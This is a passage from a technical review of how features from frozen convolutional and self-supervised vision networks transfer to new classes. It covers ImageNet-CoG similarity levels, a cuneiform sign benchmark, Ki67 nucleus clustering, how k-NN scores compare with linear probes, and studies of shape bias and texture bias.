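The 29 wins are weaker evidence about similarity than they appear. A matching test set comes from the same collection as the training set and shares its style of photograph and framing, so the network may gain from familiar pictures as well as from related classes. The comparisons also share networks, so they are not 32 independent pieces of evidence. And because a dataset either matches or doesn't, they cover only two levels of similarity and can't show how the effect changes with the degree of similarity. Yoo and colleagues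 measured similarity directly, as the cosine between the average features of each new class and the closest training class. For the bird-trained ResNet-50 above, the median was 0.68 for new birds and 0.28 for cars. But they computed it from the trained network's own features, so it partly measures the result of training and isn't an independent measure of distance.

### Adding the rest of ImageNet

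In a second experiment, Yoo and colleagues tested whether unrelated classes also help. They trained on each dataset alone, then with its related ImageNet classes, then with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They cut the ImageNet classes to about the same number of images per class as the original dataset.

| Network | Training set | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random start | Dataset alone | 27.0 | 12.5 | 36.6 | 47.9 |
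| ResNet-18, random start | With related classes | 44.9 | 13.9 | 36.8 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-18, random start | With all of ImageNet | 31.6 | 14.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, random start | Dataset alone | 21.0 | 6.6 | 37.5 | 47.4 |
| ResNet-50, random start | With related classes | 31.7 | 6.6 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-50, random start | With all of ImageNet | 32.9 | 9.7 | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet start | Dataset alone | 89.5 | 60.4 | 49.0 | 71.7 |
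| ResNet-18, ImageNet start | With related classes | 89.1 | 60.1 | 48.8 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet start | With all of ImageNet | 76.0 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 68.3 |

*Recall@1 on new classes of the same dataset, in per cent.*

Adding 40 vehicle classes improved the ResNet-18 trained from random weights by almost 18 points on cars. Adding the other 960 ImageNet classes as well reduced that gain by 13 points. The full ImageNet did worse than the related classes alone in eight of the table's twelve comparisons. Most of the exceptions involve the ResNet-50 trained from random weights, and its largest gain, on clothing, had a spread of 11.3 points across runs.

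Unrelated classes brought no clear benefit, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't predict that they would do harm. The harm may come from the mixture of images. With cars, the full ImageNet adds about 82,000 images to 8,000 car photographs, so the network trains mostly on other things. The added images also contain little that is new to a network that already has ImageNet weights.

### New classes that share a training class

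Yoo and colleagues tested the prediction about shared assignments without retraining. For each new class, they found the training class that the network predicted most often for its images. When several new classes shared a training class, they kept one of those new classes at random and removed the rest from the test. As a control, they removed the same number of new classes at random.

Removing the classes with shared assignments gave a higher Recall@1 than random removal in 53 of 64 comparisons. The average difference was 2.31 points, with a range of −6.0 to +12.7. The paper's appendix lists the average as 1.73 in one place, but its tables support 2.31.

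Removing shared assignments helped most, compared with random removal, for the ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights that had trained on a sample of all of ImageNet. On birds, it scored 35.5% with every new class in the test, 56.8% after random removal and 69.5% after removal of shared assignments. On cars, it scored 68.6% after random removal and 80.5% after removal of shared assignments. When the same design had trained on car models, removing shared assignments made no difference on new cars. ImageNet has only a few dozen kinds of vehicle, so a network trained on it must assign many car models to the same kind, whereas a network trained on 98 car models can spread new models across them.

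The result fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Two new classes that the network assigns to the same training class are likely to look alike, and removing one of two similar classes makes any test easier. The experiment would be stronger if it compared pairs of new classes that people judge equally similar, some assigned to the same training class and some to different ones.

### Grading new classes by semantic distance

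To get more than two levels of similarity, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-CoG. They started from the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 concepts, which WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of English, arranges in a hierarchy. They measured how closely two concepts a and b are related by Lin similarity:

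sim(a, b) = 2·IC(s) / (IC(a) + IC(b)), with IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here s is the narrowest category that contains both concepts, and p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c. In a dictionary of 1,000 concepts, suppose the narrowest category containing two cat breeds is "cat", which covers 10 concepts. Their similarity is 2 × 4.61 / (6.91 + 6.91), or about 0.67. If the narrowest category were "animal", with 400 concepts, their similarity would be about 0.13.

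Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked 5,146 suitable new concepts by their similarity to the closest of the usual 1,000 ImageNet training classes. They divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 concepts, with level 1 the most similar, and trained a linear classifier on frozen, L2-normalised features for each level.

With one labelled image per class, logistic regression comes close to a nearest-neighbour test. Under strong weight decay, it gives each class a weight vector proportional to its example minus the average example. Subtracting the average shifts every class's score by the same amount, so classes are ranked by the cosine similarity between their example and the test image. The match is only approximate because Sariyildiz and colleagues tuned the weight decay.

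| ResNet-50 training | Labelled images per class | Training classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1 | 45.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | All | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| CutMix | 1 | 66.8 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| CutMix | All | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 52.9 | 45.8 |
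| DINO | 1 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| DINO | All | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent among 1,000 classes, where guessing scores 0.1%. CutMix pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels. DINO trains without labels.*

With one labelled image per class, the ordinary classifier lost 19 points between its training classes and the most similar new classes, then 14 more over the next four levels. With all the labelled images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), it lost eight points at the first step and 16 over the next four. A one-shot test is therefore much more sensitive to whether classes are new, and its scores fall more slowly after that first step.

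CutMix raised one-shot accuracy by almost 22 points on the training classes but lowered it slightly at the three most distant levels. With all the labelled images, it did worse than the ordinary classifier on every new level. This matches Kornblith and colleagues' finding that losses which separate the training classes more can make features less useful for other datasets.

The DINO rows help to separate the two causes in the dog experiment. DINO was trained on the same ImageNet images but without labels, so it could not fit its features to the class labels. With all the labelled images, its accuracy still fell by 17 points from the training classes to level 5, compared with 24 for the ordinary classifier, so most of the ordinary classifier's drop probably comes from harder classes or less familiar images. With one labelled image, which is the test closest to nearest-neighbour classification,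 DINO's accuracy fell by 11 points and the ordinary classifier's by 33, so most of the drop there seems to come from training on labels. However, DINO's accuracy was lower on the training classes, which left less room for it to fall.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also retrained the whole network on each level to check whether the levels differed only in difficulty. The frozen features fell further behind the retrained network at levels more distant from the training classes, so difficulty isn't the only difference. However, the retrained networks had started from the same ImageNet weights, which could have lowered their accuracy at the distant levels too.

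The distance between two classes in a dictionary also only approximates how different they look. When Sariyildiz and colleagues instead ranked the concepts by the similarity of their written descriptions, accuracy fell less steeply from level to level, so the rate of decline depends partly on the distance measure.

### Cuneiform signs

ImageNet has no classes that closely resemble cuneiform, the ancient writing system of wedges pressed into clay. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (Niaz, Alper and colleagues, 2026) compares two transformers of the same design on cuneiform signs. Both were trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images, one on ImageNet and the other on 940,602 cropped pictures of signs. Niaz and colleagues froze both models and classified 39,419 test pictures of 218 signs by cosine similarity to 105,872 labelled pictures.

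The ImageNet transformer got 6.1% right with one neighbour and 8.4% with 20, while always guessing the most common sign would score 4.1%. The cuneiform transformer got 13.7% with one neighbour and 17.0% with 20. Linear probes did much better, with 25.2% on the ImageNet transformer's features and 43.7% on the cuneiform transformer's, so plain distance missed much of the information in the features. The signs are not too hard to tell apart, since the ImageNet transformer reached 83.9% after retraining on all the labels. The paper reports results on this benchmark for only one convolutional network, a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. It reached 79.6%, but the paper gives no nearest-neighbour score for its frozen features.

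Niaz and colleagues also compared signs across historical periods. With Old Babylonian signs as the labelled examples and Neo-Assyrian signs as the test images, the ImageNet transformer scored 3.3% and the cuneiform transformer 5.0%, while always guessing the most common sign scored 4.7%. Many signs changed shape so much between the periods that a distance based on appearance can't match the two versions.

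The study supports the idea that features transfer poorly to very different images, but it doesn't measure how poorly the features of convolutional classifiers transfer. Neither transformer was trained on class labels, and training to fill in hidden parts of images doesn't reward distances that are useful for nearest-neighbour classification, so the ImageNet transformer might score badly on photographs too. The cuneiform transformer was also trained on unlabelled pictures of the same 218 signs, so the signs were not entirely new to it.

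### Keeping the test classes fixed

In most of these experiments, moving the new classes further from the training classes also changed the test. Dog tasks are harder than mixed ones, and each ImageNet-CoG level has its own classes. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (2021) raises a related problem with the usual metric-learning test, which has a single split of the classes and so can't measure how performance changes with distance. It proposes a series of splits of measurably increasing difficulty, built from the standard datasets. But each new split has new test classes, so a fall in accuracy could still come from harder classes rather than greater distance.

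Researchers could measure how fast accuracy falls by keeping the test classes fixed and changing only the training classes. The test classes might be 20 dog breeds, 20 kinds of vehicle and 20 musical instruments. For the dogs, they would train the same convolutional network from random weights on several sets of 400 classes with 500 images each. One set would include the test breeds, the next would replace them with other breeds, and further sets would contain no dogs, no mammals and finally no animals. The vehicles and instruments would need matching series, because results from one group could reflect something specific to that group.

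The distance between the new classes and the training classes would have to be measured independently of the networks being tested, for example with WordNet and with a separate network trained without labels. Each network would be tested on identical one-shot and five-shot tasks, some with five classes from the same group and some with classes from different groups. Both a nearest-neighbour rule and a linear probe would label the images.

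If accuracy on mixed tasks barely changed but accuracy on all-dog tasks fell sharply as soon as the other breeds were removed from the training set, the features would be general for coarse distinctions and specialised for fine ones. A steady decline on both would mean that similarity to the training classes matters throughout. If even the network trained on the test breeds did badly on all-dog tasks, much of the 30-point drop in 2016 would have come from the difficulty of telling breeds apart with one photograph of each.

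## What a nearest-neighbour score says about the features themselves

A frozen network can do badly on a nearest-neighbour test because its features lack the information that tells the new classes apart, or because that information accounts for too little of the distance between images. A low score on its own therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

### A low score with nearly perfect features

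Suppose the averages of two classes are 2 units apart on one axis of feature space, and the images of each class vary around their average on that axis with a standard deviation of 0.2. On 100 other axes, images vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to class. A linear classifier that uses only the first axis can put its boundary midway between the two averages. Each average is then 1 unit, or five standard deviations, from the boundary, so the classifier would mislabel about three images in ten million.

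With one labelled example per class, the 1-NN rule assigns a test image from class A to the class of the closer example. On each irrelevant axis, the squared difference between two images averages 2, so the 100 axes together add about 200 to each squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 28. The class difference adds 2², or 4, to the squared distance from the class B example. The gap between the two squared distances therefore averages 4 but has a standard deviation of about 35, so the rule picks the right class about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

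More labelled examples help the nearest-centroid rule much more than the 1-NN rule. The centroid rule reaches 62% accuracy with five examples per class, 91% with 100 and 99.96% with 1,000, because averaging cancels the irrelevant variation and the classes vary little along the line between their means. With 1,000 examples per class, the 1-NN rule labels about two-thirds of images correctly.

Standardising the features to give every axis the same overall spread would not help here. Because the two classes lie 2 units apart, the first axis already has an overall standard deviation of 1.02, almost the same as the others. The problem is the number of irrelevant axes, not their scale. Dividing each axis by its spread within a class would raise one-shot accuracy to about 99%, but measuring that spread requires labelled images of the new classes. A linear probe needs them too, since one example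 per class is not enough to identify which of the 101 axes matters.

Without the first axis, every rule would score 50%. The one-shot scores would therefore differ by five points between features that allow almost perfect classification and features that contain no information about the classes. A linear probe trained on plenty of labelled images would easily distinguish them.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can also succeed where a linear one fails. For example, the images of class A might form tight clusters at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those of class B at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The 1-NN rule then classifies every image correctly once it has an example from each cluster, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four clusters correctly. Neither score is an upper limit on the other. A high nearest-neighbour score on new classes, well above what raw pixels give, is good evidence that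 distances between the features separate those classes. A low score counts against the features only if a linear probe also does badly, and even then a non-linear classifier might succeed.

### Seven networks and one stain

*K-CLUE* (Vieira, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to the worked example. The researchers wanted to sort cell nuclei in breast cancer tissue by whether they contain Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. Staining colours nuclei with Ki67 brown and the others blue. They ran pictures of single nuclei through seven frozen networks, including three general-purpose convolutional ones, kept the directions that held 90% of the variance, and split the nuclei into two groups with k-means. K-means is a clustering method, but it depends on the same Euclidean distance as nearest-neighbour classification.

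They scored the groups with F1, which falls when the method misses brown nuclei or includes blue ones. They then repeated the clustering after whitening, which rescales each retained direction to the same variance.

| Network | What varied most in its features | F1 | F1 after whitening | Linear probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | Stain | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.990 |
| DINOv3 (small transformer) | Stain | 92.8% | 94.6% | 0.991 |
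| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Stain | 92.6% | 94.8% | 0.993 |
| ResNet-101 | Stain | 87.8% | 94.4% | 0.983 |
| UNI2 (pathology) | Which picture the nucleus came from | 66.8% | 94.3% | 0.996 |
| Virchow2 (pathology) | Brightness | 61.4% | 93.8% | 0.996 |
| HoVer-NeXt (pathology) | Size of the nucleus | 50.4% | 94.2% | 0.993 |

*The second column gives the measured property most strongly associated with the direction of largest variance. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random brown nucleus above a random blue one.*

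The three networks built for pathology images look poor at this task when judged by clustering alone, but two of them are the best of the seven when judged by linear probe. Across the networks, F1 had a correlation of 0.955 with how closely the direction of greatest variance followed the stain. In HoVer-NeXt, the stain was mainly in the direction of second-greatest variance, and nucleus size accounted for more of the variance.

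Whitening worked here because a few high-variance directions outweighed the stain in the distances. It would do nothing in the worked example. The task was also easy, since hand-designed colour measurements did about as well as the networks. Whitening might not help as much with a distinction that depends on many weak features.

A linear probe can undo a rescaling of individual feature axes by adjusting its weights, so the rescaling doesn't affect how well a probe without a weight penalty could do. But it changes distances, so it can change which points are nearest neighbours. Only shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole feature space is certain to preserve them.

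### A standard score for self-supervised models

Self-supervised networks have no classification accuracy of their own, so researchers need another way to rank them. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists three main tests, from simplest to most complex: k-NN, a linear probe and retraining the whole network. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers that used k-NN, including a 2018 paper on instance discrimination, which trains a network to tell each image apart from all the others, and the 2021 paper on DINO. k-NN is attractive because it needs no training, and so no learning rate or schedule.

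Nearest-neighbour evaluation still needs settings, which differ between papers. *Momentum Contrastive Learning with Enhanced Negative Sampling and Hard Negative Filtering* (2025) uses 200 neighbours, and *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) uses 20. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a simple majority vote and reports the better of its results with 10 and 20 neighbours.

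Many papers weight the votes, giving a neighbour with cosine similarity s a weight of exp(s/T), where T is a temperature. The choice of T can change the prediction even when the features and neighbours stay the same. Suppose the nearest neighbour belongs to class A with a cosine of 0.8, and the next three belong to class B with cosines of 0.7. At T = 0.07, the value in the denoising paper, the class A neighbour counts 4.2 times as much as each of the others, so the prediction is A. At T = 0.1, the value in the momentum paper, it counts 2.7 times as much, so the prediction is B.

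In *Masked Swingers* (2026), Fuller, Lowe and colleagues standardised and L2-normalised the features, then searched at least 144 combinations of k and T for every model and dataset, choosing the best on the evaluation images. This probably inflates most scores only slightly, because they tuned only two settings on tens of thousands of images, and they treated every model alike. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses a safer procedure in its tests on labelling parts of images, choosing k and the distance on held-out training data.

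For transformers, the choice of feature vector can matter more than any of this. Fuller and colleagues tested public models with both the summary vector that a transformer computes for the whole image and the average of its vectors for the image patches. On ImageNet, LeJEPA beat ColorMAE by 61.1% to 53.8% with the summary vector but lost by 51.9% to 55.1% with the average. A convolutional network that ends in average pooling has one obvious vector to use, so its scores mostly avoid this ambiguity.

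### Where k-NN and linear probes part

Marks and colleagues scored 26 self-supervised networks on ImageNet, all ResNet-50s or mid-sized transformers. The rankings by k-NN and by linear probe had a correlation of 0.99 when they normalised the features first. Normalising made a large difference to some models, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and none to DINO, so part of the disagreement between the two scores in older papers may come from unnormalised features. Both scores predicted the models' rankings on eleven other datasets about equally well, with average correlations of 0.84 for k-NN and 0.85 for the probe.

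Tests whose scores correlate at 0.99 across models of very different quality can still disagree about similar models, and new papers usually compare similar models. The next table shows how far one model led another on each test.

| Comparison | Lead by k-NN | Lead by linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| LocaLeJEPA over LeJEPA, modified ResNet-50 | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| LocaLeJEPA over LeJEPA, small transformer | +11.2 | +10.5 |
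| LocaLeJEPA over LeJEPA, large transformer | +1.3 | +6.3 |
| Half-Swingers over masked autoencoder, 100 passes | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| Half-Swingers over masked autoencoder, 800 passes | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| Selected 10% of satellite images over the full archive | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Selected 1% of satellite images over another full archive | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Supervised transformer over self-supervised MoCo v3 | +5.0 | −0.7 |

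*Percentage points. All but the first row concern transformers.*

The first three rows come from *LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026), which changed the loss of the LeJEPA method and kept the training settings the same within each row. The ResNet-50 is a version that handles rotated and mirrored images consistently. Within each network design, the two tests ranked the variants in the same order, except for two ResNet-50 variants that scored within half a point of each other on both. The tests agreed less across designs. With the original loss and the same settings, the ResNet-50 beat the small transformer by 39.7% to 38.9% on k-NN but lost by 48.8% to 51.6% on the linear probe. For the large transformer, the new loss barely changed the k-NN score but had a larger effect on the linear-probe score.

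Fuller and colleagues modified the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Their Half-Swingers method uses the summary vector of one altered copy of an image to help reconstruct another copy. After 800 passes through the data, it scored higher than the original with k-NN and slightly lower with a linear probe. Retraining the whole network gave almost equal accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0%. A stronger variant, Full-Swingers, was almost 11 points behind the original by linear probe on ImageNet. But on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, where each character gets the label of its single nearest example, it was 83% accurate and the original was 48% accurate.

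The satellite rows are from *Less Is More* (Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers trained networks on small, varied selections from huge image archives. The two tests agreed on the larger gain and disagreed on the smaller one. The researchers advise caution about small differences because the cost of training limited them to few independent runs.

The last row shows the clearest reversal, from an ImageNet comparison in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021). A transformer trained on labels scored 77.3% with k-NN and 75.7% with a new linear layer, while the same architecture trained with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, scored 72.2% and 76.4%. The supervised network was trained on labels for the same classes used in the test, which may have tightened the clusters that k-NN relies on. But the supervised ResNet-50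 in the same study scored 72.7% with k-NN and 76.0% with a linear layer, so training on labels doesn't always give k-NN the advantage.

Medical images give mixed results too. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that networks with ImageNet weights generally did better with a linear classifier than with k-NN, with some exceptions. *DINO-MX* (2025) reports that k-NN beat a linear probe by 10–25% on two sets of small medical images, and attributes the gap to complex, non-linear structure in the features. The four-cluster example shows this is possible, but a badly trained linear probe would produce the same gap.

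### Does k-NN escape the objection to fitted probes?

A linear probe on ResNet-50 features has about two million weights for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and some of its accuracy comes from the labelled images used to fit them. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) argue in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* that a probe's result reflects both the features and the fitted classifier. They cite Hewitt and Liang's earlier point that a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. The problem is extreme in a 5-way 5-shot task, where a linear classifier with 2,048 features can almost always separate the 25 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Testing on new images guards against memorisation, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the labels.

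Chandrasekhar and Melnyk supplement fitted probes with a second kind, which multiplies the feature vector x by a fixed random vector a and is never trained. They measured how closely these projections tracked which images would eventually be hard for the network. During training, the link grew stronger for two tasks, estimating the slope of surfaces and filling in missing parts of pictures, but stayed near its starting level for a transformer learning to classify small photographs. Fitted linear probes could follow a different course over the same training, so what a probe can learn to extract can change differently from what is easy to extract without learning.

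Euclidean distance is closely related to these fixed probes. If the entries of a are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

average of (a·x − a·y)² = ‖x − y‖²

The squared distance between two images is the average squared difference that fixed random probes would measure between them. To this extent, k-NN avoids the objection about fitting weights to the new classes, because its weights stay fixed.

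A k-NN score also depends on things other than the features. On ImageNet, k-NN stores about 1.3 million feature vectors, or more than 2.5 billion numbers, so it draws on the labelled images more heavily than a linear probe does. With enough labelled images, it can do fairly well on mediocre features. The score also depends on the choice of scaling, k and temperature, and the K-CLUE results show that scaling alone can move a distance-based score by 44 points. The most useful control is to apply the same rule to raw pixels or to the features of an untrained network. In Vinyals and colleagues' ImageNet tasks, raw pixels scored about 42% where chance was 20%, so more than a quarter of the possible improvement over chance required no learned features.

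Distance also includes differences that have no effect on the network's own answers. Split each feature vector x into two perpendicular parts, u + v, where v is the part that the classification layer's weights cancel, so that Wv = 0. For two images,

‖x − x′‖² = ‖u − u′‖² + ‖v − v′‖²

The class scores depend only on u. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes has 2,048 features and only 1,000 rows in W, so at least 1,048 dimensions affect the neighbours but not the scores. A nearest-neighbour test can therefore reveal things about the features that the network's predictions don't, but it can also fail for reasons that don't affect those predictions.

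### Equal scores from different features

Two networks that each label 90% of images correctly may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. With two classes, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images. Even if they give identical answers, they could be relying on different properties of the images. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used nearest neighbours to find out which properties matter.

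The method comes from research on children. A child who learns a new word for an object tends to apply it to other things of the same shape, not the same colour. Psychologists test this with triples of objects. They name the first, show a second that matches its shape but not its colour and a third that matches its colour but not its shape, and ask which of the two has the same name.

Ritter and colleagues gave such triples to an Inception network trained on ImageNet, the same kind of baseline that had scored 87.6% on new ImageNet classes.

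1. Run the first image, the shape match and the colour match through the frozen network, and keep the features that feed its classification layer.
2. Treat the shape match and the colour match as two labelled examples with different labels.
3. Give the first image the label of whichever example is nearer. Ritter and colleagues tried both Euclidean and cosine distance, got similar results, and reported the Euclidean ones.
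4. Count the share of triples in which the shape match wins. They call this share the shape bias, and 0.5 means no preference.

They used two sets of pictures. The first, from the psychologist Linda Smith, had ten triples of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds, for 50 triples. The second had 30 triples on white backgrounds, which the team found with Google Image Search. In one of these, a silver tuning fork had a black tuning fork as its shape match and a silver guitar capo as its colour match.

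The shape bias was 0.68 on the psychologists' pictures (34 of 50 triples) and 0.97 on the team's own (29 of 30). Shape matches were probably easier in the team's set. A tuning fork and a capo are different kinds of object, and networks trained on ImageNet learn to tell kinds of object apart, so the effect of shape in that set is hard to separate from the effect of kind. The varied backgrounds in the psychologists' pictures also added differences unrelated to shape or colour.

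They then trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

| | Psychologists' pictures | Team's own pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average shape bias, start of training | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Average shape bias, end of training | 0.628 | 0.958 |
| Standard deviation between networks, end of training | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | 0.15 | −0.06 |

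All 15 reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The preference for shape appeared long before accuracy levelled off, then fluctuated within a single network by up to three standard deviations during the rest of training. Ritter and colleagues call the variation surprisingly strong. A standard deviation of 0.049 is two or three triples out of 50, and the 50 contain only ten sets of objects, so a larger collection of pictures would be needed to measure how different the networks really were. Still, the networks differed at nearly equal accuracy, so an accuracy score doesn't determine what the neighbours have in common.

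Matching Networks trained on the features of a frozen Inception network showed the same preference. Their scores of 0.70 and 1.0 stayed constant during training and closely followed the bias of whichever Inception network supplied the features, so training a new comparison rule did not change what the comparison relied on.

Ritter and colleagues caution that a system for telling fruit apart from one example each should not rely on such features without checking, since colour often defines a fruit. They also acknowledge that the test describes the network's behaviour but doesn't explain what inside the network causes it. The test measures only which property counts for more in the distance, so features with a shape bias of 0.97 can still encode colour. In the K-CLUE study, stain colour was the property most strongly associated with the largest direction in the features of three general-purpose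 convolutional networks, because the nuclei were all roughly similar in shape and varied mainly in colour.

### Shape against texture

Two years later, Robert Geirhos and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and asked networks and people to name the object. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%.

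The two studies are compatible because they test different cues and use different measurements. Ritter and colleagues set shape against colour, while Geirhos and colleagues set it against texture. Geirhos and colleagues also used the network's class probabilities, with the ImageNet classes grouped into 16 broad categories, instead of nearest neighbours. Their result therefore concerns only the part of the features that affects the class scores, and a nearest-neighbour version of their test could give a different result on the same network.

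Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that networks classified images mostly by texture, even when a trained classifier could recover shape from their hidden layers. As with the stain in the pathology networks, the information was present but the decision rule gave it little weight. They also found that the training images affected this bias much more than the network's design did. Gentler cropping, together with colour distortion, noise and blur, produced networks that classified mostly by shape.

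Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object to forcing a choice between two conflicting cues, so they weakened shape, texture or colour in ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. Their test also uses class predictions, but their objection to forced choices applies equally to Ritter and colleagues' triples. A network that used both shape and colour but relied slightly more on shape would choose the shape match almost every time and get a shape bias close to 1.
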